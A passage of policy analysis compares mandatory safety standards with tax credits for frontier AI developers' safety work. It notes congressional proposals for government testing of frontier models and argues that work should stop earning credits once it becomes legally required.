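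A mandatory standard can require the $100m programme without any credit, leaving the developer to bear the cost. Because the standard also binds rivals, a developer loses less by being careful. But regulators can only require what they know how to specify. Arbel therefore sees credits as a way to discover what future standards should require, and as the more realistic policy while Washington opposes regulation. That political argument has weakened since April. By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would let the government test frontier models and block dangerous ones, as Hashim and colleagues report, though none had become law. If testing becomes compulsory, a credit for it would pay developers to obey the law, so work should stop qualifying for the credit once it is required.
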